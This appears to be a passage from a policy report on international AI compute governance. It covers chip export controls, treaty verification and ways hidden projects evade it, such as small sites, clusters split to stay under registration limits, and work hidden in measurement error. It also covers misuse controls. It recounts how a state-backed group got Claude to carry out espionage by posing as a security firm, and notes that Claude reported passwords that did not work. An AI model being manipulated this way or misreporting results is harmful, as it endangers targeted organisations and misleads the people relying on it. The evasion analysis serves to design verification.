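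Opponents argue that the controls fail to stop determined buyers and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long said that excluding American companies helps their Chinese competitors. The Chinese government's refusal to admit most of the H200s fits this argument, because a government desperate for computing power would not leave 600,000 good chips in storage. But Chinese companies did want them, and some had obtained about 10,000 each. The government seems willing to accept a shortage now to build an industry that the United States cannot cut off.

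It is harder to say how much of that industry exists because of the controls. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the first AI chip rules. The controls surely made the goal more urgent and gave Chinese customers a reason to buy inferior domestic chips. But the restrictions on chipmaking equipment also slowed production of those chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had an interest in showing that the policy worked.

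The evidence so far suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but have not cut them off from it. People who call the controls a failure rely heavily on chips that Washington licensed or that Chinese firms could rent, which are weaker evidence of what strict enforcement could achieve. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast from the bank Jefferies that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, which indicates how large the rental market could be. Even the lower figure is more than 17 times the value of all the orders in the Super Micro case. Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If Nvidia is right, the policy will harm it much less than it harms China.

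The advantage is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how fast Chinese factories improve. A leaky control provides a long delay if they need ten years to match foreign chips, but if they need only three, the United States may have given up its influence over Chinese buyers for a short delay. The rule on foreign data centres will provide better evidence than the past four years could, because it closes the largest lawful route while domestic supply is still limited. If Chinese developers keep training ever larger models through 2027, they will have found other chips or other ways to reach American ones.

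## Could a state hide a large AI project?

Unlike a smuggler, who has to deceive customs officers and the police, a government hiding an AI project from its treaty partners commands them, and often controls the power company and the airspace as well. Koopmanschap and Barten divide catching such a government into three problems: sending new chips only to monitored sites, finding the chips that already exist elsewhere, and preventing the owners of monitored chips from using them for forbidden work.

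They expect the controls on new chips described earlier to hold up well, and in the worst case governments could halt production at the few plants that make leading chips. These plants are too large and complex to hide, so a secret one is not yet a realistic danger. If smaller plants ever become good enough to make such chips, they should still be easier to find than the data centres that would use them.

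Monitored chips are also a manageable problem, at least technically. Inspectors would have access to the building, watch the machines on camera, and measure power use and network traffic. If doubts remained, they could have the hardware switched off and check that it stayed off. But if the host state broke with the agreement, its soldiers would control whether the hardware was on or off. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such political obstacles out of their analysis. Expelling inspectors would at least alert everyone that the response window had opened, whereas a hidden site gives no such warning.

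### What a hidden site looks like

As noted earlier, finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as the threshold falls, largely because fewer chips give off less heat. An H100 and its share of the server draw about a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them draw about 10 MW, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres, the space 10,000 chips need. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

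The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the speed assumed earlier for an H100.

| H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9.5 months |
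| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing unusual | 5 years | 50 years |

The strictest proposal in the comparison bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s. The threshold is 16 because that many chips would take five years to break the ban (last row). Sites with between 16 and 10,000 chips are difficult to police. A site with 1,000 chips could break the ban in a month, and satellite images would give inspectors little reason to investigate it.

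The evidence for a limit of about 10 MW is thin. It comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to distinguish data centres from other buildings. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). A classifier that normally finds half of such sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

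Other methods have similar limits. A power company's records can show a data centre's steady use of electricity day and night, but smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. A government can also generate the power on site, which keeps it out of those records. The heaviest network traffic in a training run stays inside the building, so monitoring outside connections would miss it. Sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery even when the site is underground, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can confirm suspicions about a site but are little use for finding one.

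Small sites are also easier to hide because far more innocent buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. If a screening method wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites, inspectors would have 3 to 13 false leads at the higher threshold and 100 to 300 at the lower. Those figures cover only known data centres, and millions of ordinary American businesses also use about as much power as a 100-chip site.

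All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in the most lenient of the proposed bans, in nine and a half months.

Ownership records account for more chips than satellite images do, but they don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI could name the owners of more than three-quarters of the leading chips, but it identified sites holding only 15 per cent of them. It searched only for large sites and used only public sources, so a government should be able to locate more.

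### As less compute is needed

Better algorithms will make small sites more dangerous. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in three years and four months. A thousand chips could then do in a month what takes 10,000 chips a month today, and the site would shrink until satellites could probably no longer recognise it. If chips also doubled their work per watt every two years, the same job would need about 0.3 MW instead of the 10 MW it needs today.

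Regulators can lower the threshold as compute needs decline, but it will then cover sites that inspectors cannot find. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that restricting research might slow this decline, though they do not estimate by how much.

### Splitting the work into small pieces

A state could also divide its project among many clusters that are each too small to require registration. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, examined this weakness in its own draft treaty, the one with the 16-chip rule, in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The draft already banned joining small clusters for a forbidden job, but if inspectors found one cluster, its owner could deny any connection with the others.

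Slow connections used to make such a project impractical. During training, the chips must repeatedly exchange the adjustments each has calculated. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, a full exchange is a terabyte. Sending that takes about five minutes at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treats linked machines as one cluster, and more than two hours at one gigabit per second.

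Researchers have found ways to train models while sending much less data. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that trained models with billions of weights to similar quality using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It concludes that such methods undermine policies that depend on monitoring large data centres. So far, the evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post, says the largest decentralised training run was about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading runs. It also cites an estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

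MIRI would fix this by counting memory as well as speed. Under the amended draft, a cluster must register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits how much of a model a cluster can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. In MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites. MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and argues that a state could not possibly keep them all quiet.

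That argument is persuasive for a very large project but weaker for one that only just breaks the treaty. A thousand H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. In clusters of 16, they would fill 63 sites, which would be enough if splitting the work did not reduce efficiency. Even if the project needed five times as many, a government could staff the roughly 300 sites with a small, carefully chosen team. MIRI's figures also come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

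A customer can also split rented computing among several providers, as with the American rule on foreign data centres. Three orders of 4 × 10^24 FLOP together exceed a limit of 10^25 by 20 per cent, but each looks lawful to the company that receives it. To catch this, the companies must identify the real customer and report its use to a body that can add up the figures. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks, while five include reports of compute use. The parts of a single training run must also keep exchanging data, so providers can look for regular traffic between supposedly unrelated accounts. MIRI concedes that an evader can disguise such links, but the disguise adds cost and more ways to make a mistake.

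### Six layers of checking

A treaty would combine several methods of checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for doing so. Baker also wrote the review of nuclear verification discussed earlier. The plan is for rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, and it has six largely independent layers.

| Layer | How it would work | What is still missing or uncertain |
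|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Software that can check a job's code despite disguise; a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design; secure designs that chipmakers adopt |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Suitable taps; proof that a cluster ran only the declared job; small computing clusters that both sides can guard |
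| Analog sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and secure computers rerun samples of it | Suitable sensors; tamper-proof enclosures; accurate models of power use; tests for data designed to fool a rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | No new technology needed, but success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No new technology needed, but some people lie well |
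| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use, but other governments find the evidence hard to check |

The sensor layer resembles a financial audit. Meters record how much computing a data centre's chips did during the month, and the owner has to declare jobs that account for all of it. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared jobs to check whether they get the same results. If 1 per cent of the pieces are false, rerunning 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece.

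However, the accounts will never balance perfectly, so a cheat can hide work within the margin of error. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 5 per cent error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months. A large declared site with poor instruments can therefore hide as much forbidden work as a smaller secret site.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheats could evade the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers have built these systems and tried hard to break them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a system that data centres could quickly add to their existing machines. Harack and colleagues favour starting such research before negotiations begin, because it would lower the cost of an agreement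 and ease the security worries that discourage governments from signing one.

### Adding layers does not always help

Imperfect layers of detection can work well together. If three layers each catch half of violations independently, a violation gets past all three one time in eight, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign informants are not fully independent, because they all depend on someone being willing to talk. A security service that frightens staff into silence could make all three fail at once, and the combined detection rate might then be little better than 50 per cent.

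Layers of detection also add up only if a government has to get past all of them to cheat. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only 40 per cent at hidden ones. A government that can choose between them will use a hidden site, so the treaty's effective detection rate is 40 per cent. Raising the rate at declared sites to 99 per cent would not change this. In the simplest inspection game described earlier, a 40 per cent rate is enough to deter a government that would lose three times what it stood to gain, but far too low to deter one whose gain is three times its loss.

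Baker and colleagues intend each layer, when complete, to be able to verify compliance by itself. But a tap or a power meter cannot measure chips in a building that inspectors do not know about. Much of the unfinished technology would therefore strengthen checks on declared sites, while finding hidden ones would still rely heavily on people, records and intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten found the same imbalance in the proposals they compared. They do not conclude that all research should shift to finding hidden sites, since progress there may be harder.

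Another way to strengthen the weak route is to make it less rewarding. A government deciding how to cheat weighs the gain from each route as well as the risk of being caught. It may choose to cheat at a declared site with 100,000 chips rather than at a hidden one with 1,000, even if inspectors watch the declared site more closely. Strict control of new chips keeps the hidden site small and its equipment old, which reduces the gain from cheating there even if detection does not improve.

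### How many people must keep the secret?

The value of the whistleblower layer depends on how many people know about the project and how likely each of them is to talk. If each has a one in a thousand chance of informing in any year, independently of the others, a project known to 100 people has about a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year. With 1,000 people the chance is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. A project known to 100 people also has a 63 per cent chance of exposure over ten years, the same as one known to 1,000 people has in a single year.

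The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to assume that rate. If Biopreparat had 20,000 staff during the 14 years from the start of the Biological Weapons Convention to Vladimir Pasechnik's defection, it had one important defector in 280,000 person-years of work. At Biopreparat's rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 4 per cent chance of exposure in ten years.

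The comparison probably makes secrecy look too easy, because many of Biopreparat's employees knew little beyond their own tasks and Soviet citizens could rarely travel. But Biopreparat's history is still hard to reconcile with MIRI's claim that a state could not keep a large network secret. A builder may believe that a secret site is an ordinary data centre, and a technician who repairs two servers may have no idea what they are computing. The risk of a leak depends on how many people understand the project and can safely contact someone abroad. Treaty partners can increase that number by offering asylum, rewards and a secure way to report. But the more research AI systems can do on their own, the fewer people a secret project will need.

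A larger project is therefore harder to hide, whether it occupies one site or hundreds. One large site is easier to see from above, while hundreds of small ones need more people to run them. The projects most likely to escape notice are small enough to avoid both problems, and they will become more capable as compute needs fall.

### The secret project in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed public attempt to work out what a hidden project could achieve. The scenario, published in July 2026, recommends an agreement called Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. New and existing chips would go to data centres that both countries could inspect. In one branch of the scenario, China cheats by building a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric dam, where it has its own power supply.

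Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the calculation in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Inspectors would use sales records and searches to track 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The scenario gives the secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That matches the 1.5 per cent figure if it refers only to China's chips and China has about 33 million, a sixth of the world total. Astral Codex Ten supports this reading, since it applies the 98.5 per cent to China's chips when it explains what the United States could be confident of. If the 1.5 per cent referred to the world's chips and China held all the missing ones, the secret project would have 3 million, six times as many.

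Even the smaller project could break any limit discussed here. At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s would pass 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. Plan A's safety therefore depends on how far a single forbidden model is from a decisive advantage. In the scenario, about half of the world's chips are used for AI research, which gives the open projects 200 times as much compute as the secret one. If progress depended only on chips, the secret project would need 200 years to do what the open projects do in one. The estimate of a little over a decade must therefore include large gains from other sources, such as better algorithms.

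That makes algorithms the most important point of dispute. Plan A requires AI research to be public, so a secret project could read about every new idea. In the discussion that the AI Futures Project opened about the plan, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover a far more efficient algorithm, after which limits on large data centres would stop protecting anyone. Another replied that the plan includes serious efforts to slow such discoveries. A third estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of compute, in which case a small secret project could use few of the new ideas. Nobody offered strong evidence for that number, although the whole estimate is sensitive to it.

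Keeping a very efficient algorithm secret would not fully solve the problem either. If only the American and Chinese governments knew about it, each could run it on hidden chips without the other's knowledge. These are also the two governments best able to hide a project.

The 98.5 per cent figure is also open to question. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, reports the claim that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. But a government that intends to cheat can leave chips undeclared, and sales records may not reveal them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

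China could declare its smuggled chips when it joined an agreement, but American inspectors would not know how many to expect. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of the scenario's secret project. The smuggled chips would become a smaller share of China's total stock as that stock grew. If China had 33 million H100-equivalents by 2029, the median estimate of smuggled chips would be 2 per cent of the total, even if all of them still worked. Tracking 98.5 per cent of the stock is therefore possible, but only if some of the smuggled chips are accounted for and few others go missing after 2025.

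In other respects, the scenario may overstate the danger. Chips wear out, and a project that lasts more than ten years would have trouble replacing them if the controls on new chips worked. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, a project that began with 500,000 would have about 174,000 left after a decade. Intelligence agencies would also have had ten years to find the project.

Plan A favours continued growth in monitored data centres, partly because a fixed number of hidden chips becomes a smaller share of a growing total. In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, growth in compute helps the cheat and leaves less time to respond. The two analyses differ over who can use the new chips. Growth makes a treaty safer if inspectors can prevent forbidden work on the chips they monitor, but it speeds up cheating if a government can secretly divert those chips to its own project.

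Neither approach lasts indefinitely. Alexander expects agreements of this kind to become impossible once a university could afford the hardware to train a dangerous model, and thinks the two countries should finish what they need the agreement for within a couple of decades. That timeline may be optimistic. If compute needs halved every year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train when the agreement begins would take about 10^24 after ten years. A hundred H100s in a shipping container could then train it in nine and a half months.

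## How can misuse be limited when some actors ignore the rules?

A state that wants to train a forbidden model in secret needs many chips, but someone who misuses a finished model may need only an account or a downloaded file. The threat of punishment has little effect on many of these people because they are anonymous, live where the victim's police have no authority, or work for a government that protects them. A few, such as a terrorist who expects to die, do not care what happens afterwards.

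In the simplest inspection game, even near-certain detection would not deter an offender who is indifferent to punishment. Deterring other offenders depends on the chance of punishment, which is much lower than the chance that somebody notices the attack. Suppose a company notices half of all attacks, investigators identify one in five of those attackers, and police can arrest one in ten of the people identified. The chance of punishment is then 1 per cent, and the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain to deter anyone.

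Suppliers are much easier for the law to reach than attackers are. AI developers, cloud companies and firms that make DNA to order have offices, assets and customers they want to keep, and there are far fewer of them than possible attackers. A law that requires them to check customers and refuse dangerous requests can stop even an attacker who does not fear prison, unless the attacker can find a supplier that does not check.

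### Anticipating misuse

Suppliers can refuse only what they recognise as dangerous, so somebody has to work out beforehand what misuse would look like. In a threat assessment, analysts choose a type of attacker and a harmful aim, list the steps the attacker would have to take, and determine which step stops the attacker now and whether AI would make that step easier. A novice who wants to grow a virus mostly lacks knowledge and laboratory skill. A state's hacking unit has skilled people but not enough of them, so a model that does their routine work may help them more than one that gives expert advice.

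Capability tests then measure what a model can do at the difficult steps. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 2025 models began to complete expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. It also found that models outperform biologists and chemists with doctorates at solving laboratory problems on paper. These tests are fairly quick to repeat for each new model, but they do not show what an untrained person could achieve with the model's help.

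The best public evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could search the internet but not use AI models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges.

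Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had too few successes to rule out a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62. If the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed it.

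Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the steps of most procedures. In the cell-culture task, 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without them. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range around this estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no benefit.

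The weak result was partly due to bad advice, not just participants' lack of hands-on skill. The models often proposed the wrong sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the transcripts and also found frequent errors. The trial is therefore less reassuring about newer models, because better models can avoid such errors even if they cannot give a novice practice at the bench.

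Incident reports add evidence of what attackers have done. Anthropic publishes them regularly, and Malpedia's entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists 37 codes for tracked groups beside the company's September 2026 report. The number depends on how hard Anthropic looked for misuse as well as on how common it is. A developer also sees only what happens on its own service and usually decides for itself what to publish.

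### A state-backed campaign and 24,000 false accounts

The most discussed incident is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first suspicious activity to mid-September 2025. Anthropic described the group as sponsored by the Chinese state, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they were a security firm testing defences. They then used Claude against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and it carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself.

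Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the targets and shared its findings with governments and other companies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* recounts. Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had published almost none of the technical traces that would let others check it or search their own networks. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how hard that work was, and people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic acknowledged that only a few intrusions succeeded and that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring is good.

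These doubts are mainly about how much skilled labour the model replaced. They give less reason to doubt that the attackers used a commercial service, whose supplier could see what they were doing and cut them off. Arresting members of a state-backed group would have been far harder.

A second case involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude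 distillation* appeared. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where illicit copying ends and normal industry practice begins.

If Anthropic's figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could produce. A supplier that examines one account at a time could therefore miss the campaign. To detect it, the supplier would have to look for patterns across thousands of accounts. Copying also weakens controls on misuse, because the copy may have some of the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities without opening an account.

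### Identity checks, bans and tiers

Closing an account is the most common penalty for misuse, but it is weak if a new account costs little. Suppose an attacker gains 100 from an account that stays open and loses 20, the cost of a replacement, when the supplier closes it. The supplier would have to catch 83 per cent of such accounts to make the attempt unprofitable. If an identity check raises the cost of a replacement to 300, catching 25 per cent is enough. Closing accounts and checking identities therefore work much better together than separately.

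Attackers can get past identity checks with stolen documents, borrowed accounts or front companies, which take money and time to arrange. Attackers need none of these if another developer with an equally good model asks for only an email address. Developers can make bans more effective by warning one another about the people behind closed accounts. But wider identity checks leave more companies holding sensitive personal data and exclude honest users who lack the right papers or have good reason to stay anonymous.

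Developers have begun to offer access to the most dangerous cyber capabilities in tiers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain or defend important software, instead of releasing it to the public. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the public version of GPT-6 Astra would refuse advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

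Tiered access is useful in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often make the same request. A company that asks a model to find a flaw in its own software wants the same answer as an attacker who plans to exploit it. The hacking group GTG-1002 took advantage of this by posing as a security firm. Under a tiered system, the supplier would ask for proof that the firm exists and has permission to test the target, so a false story in the conversation would not be enough to get access.

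A tiered access system can fail if someone steals an approved user's credentials or an approved employee misuses their own. Its larger weakness is that each developer controls only its own models. If three developers restrict a capability and a fourth sells it to everyone, attackers will go to the fourth. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers who follow the rules may still have to wait for approval, and the restriction then burdens defenders more than attackers.

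Cloud companies can check the customers who rent their machines to run models. This could help with open-weight models, whose users need no account with the developer, but running one takes little hardware. A model with a trillion weights can fit in the memory of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. The American rule on foreign data centres starts at the equivalent of 758 H100s, so it would not cover a customer renting so few. Checking every small customer would cost much more, and an attacker could still move to a lax provider or buy the servers.

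### DNA orders as a case of partial compliance

For nearly two decades, some suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened their orders while competitors have not. Laboratories order custom DNA online, and a supplier makes it and ships it. Suppliers that screen compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is a legitimate user. An AI model may help somebody design a pathogen, but the design is harmless until somebody makes the physical material, so the supplier has a chance to stop it.

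Firms that screen have most of the DNA synthesis industry's capacity, but most firms do not publicly show that they screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that firms that screen voluntarily have roughly 80 per cent of world capacity. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be true, because a few large companies make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without advertising it. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had 40 members from ten countries in 2025 (Diggans 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*).

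The share of capacity held by suppliers that screen orders is a poor measure of protection, because a refused buyer can try another supplier. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers would refuse a dangerous order. A buyer who tries one at random fails four times out of five, but will eventually succeed by trying more suppliers if nothing happens after a refusal. If half of all refusals lead the police to the buyer before the next attempt, the chance of finding a lax supplier before being caught falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. If 95 per cent of suppliers screened, it would fall below 10 per cent.

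Partial screening therefore protects far more when suppliers report suspicious orders than when they only refuse them. The calculation also assumes that buyers can't tell which suppliers are lax, since a buyer who knew would go straight to one. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the Washington think tank IFP, therefore proposes that policies keep bad actors unsure which suppliers would fill an order. This is difficult to combine with certification, because honest laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, and the same information shows bad actors which are not, although an uncertified supplier may still screen.

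Even suppliers that screen orders may do it badly. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza genome. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium. Together the fragments were enough to reconstruct the genome, but each supplier saw only its own order. In that test, the industry's screening coverage on paper greatly overstated the actual protection.

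Lax suppliers also have a commercial advantage because they save the cost of checks, deliver sooner and attract customers who do not want to be questioned. Everyone, including these suppliers, benefits from the screening their competitors pay for. Partly for this reason, large American suppliers have supported a legal screening requirement for the whole market.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the rules across several jurisdictions. The table updates the American entry to reflect the policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026.

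| Place | Rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers; full force in October 2027 | Private buyers are exempt |
| European Union | A proposed law would make all suppliers screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Official guidance on checking orders and customers | Voluntary |
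| New Zealand | A bill would require screening | Stalled in a dispute over genetic modification |
| China | No national screening requirement | Depends on voluntary screening by large firms such as BGI |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, under the American policy, a certified supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers instead of relying on their own statements. A funded researcher who breaks the rule can lose the grant at once and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's whole institution.

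Those penalties would not deter a terrorist, who has no grant to lose, but they do push legitimate customers towards suppliers that screen. This gives suppliers a reason to seek certification, although a supplier that sells only to private customers has little to gain from it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* that a Senate bill, S. 3741, would close much of this gap by having the Department of Commerce require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers. A House bill has similar aims.

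*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, quotes scientists who welcome the policy but see other gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worries about very short pieces of DNA, which the policy does not cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, but not to the many already in use.

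American rules can still influence foreign suppliers. Buyers in the United States buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that a requirement for everyone who sells there could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would be a large improvement, but a determined buyer would turn to the other half, and China alone has about a third of the world's suppliers.

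ChinaTalk is fairly optimistic about Chinese cooperation on screening DNA orders because, unlike in arms control, a country that screens gives up no military advantage if its rival does not. This makes it easier for a government to start screening without waiting for others. But countries that screen are still exposed to the weakest supplier, since a pathogen made with DNA from a lax country can spread to them.

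Screening DNA orders may also become less effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for the foundation Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, now consider screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself, because there are new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. They also think AI agents may get past many current checks. They want better screening of short sequences, controls on contract laboratories and live pathogens, and a reliable way to pass warnings to the police. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough, which carries some weight because the foundation has long promoted it.

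### Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn

All the controls described so far depend on a supplier who can restrict an attacker's access to the tool. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that ability. Users can copy the file to private machines, where the developer cannot monitor their requests, block dangerous answers or close their accounts. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps only a little, since people with the weights can often train the refusals away. If a serious danger is discovered later, the developer can stop distributing the file but cannot delete the existing copies.

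In its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI describes this loss of control as permanent but also recognises substantial benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to an outside company. Users can adapt the model to their own work, and no supplier can change it or take it away. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Open models can also be very cheap. AISI estimates that one long cyber test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models.

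Low prices help attackers, but they also help small defenders whom a tiered system may leave out. Most open-weight models give attackers nothing new, and publishing another model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available. The argument for withholding weights is strongest for the first model with a given dangerous ability, because releasing it gives everyone that ability at once. Before anyone releases such a model, restraint by other developers is still valuable because it delays the first release.

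AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The estimated lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

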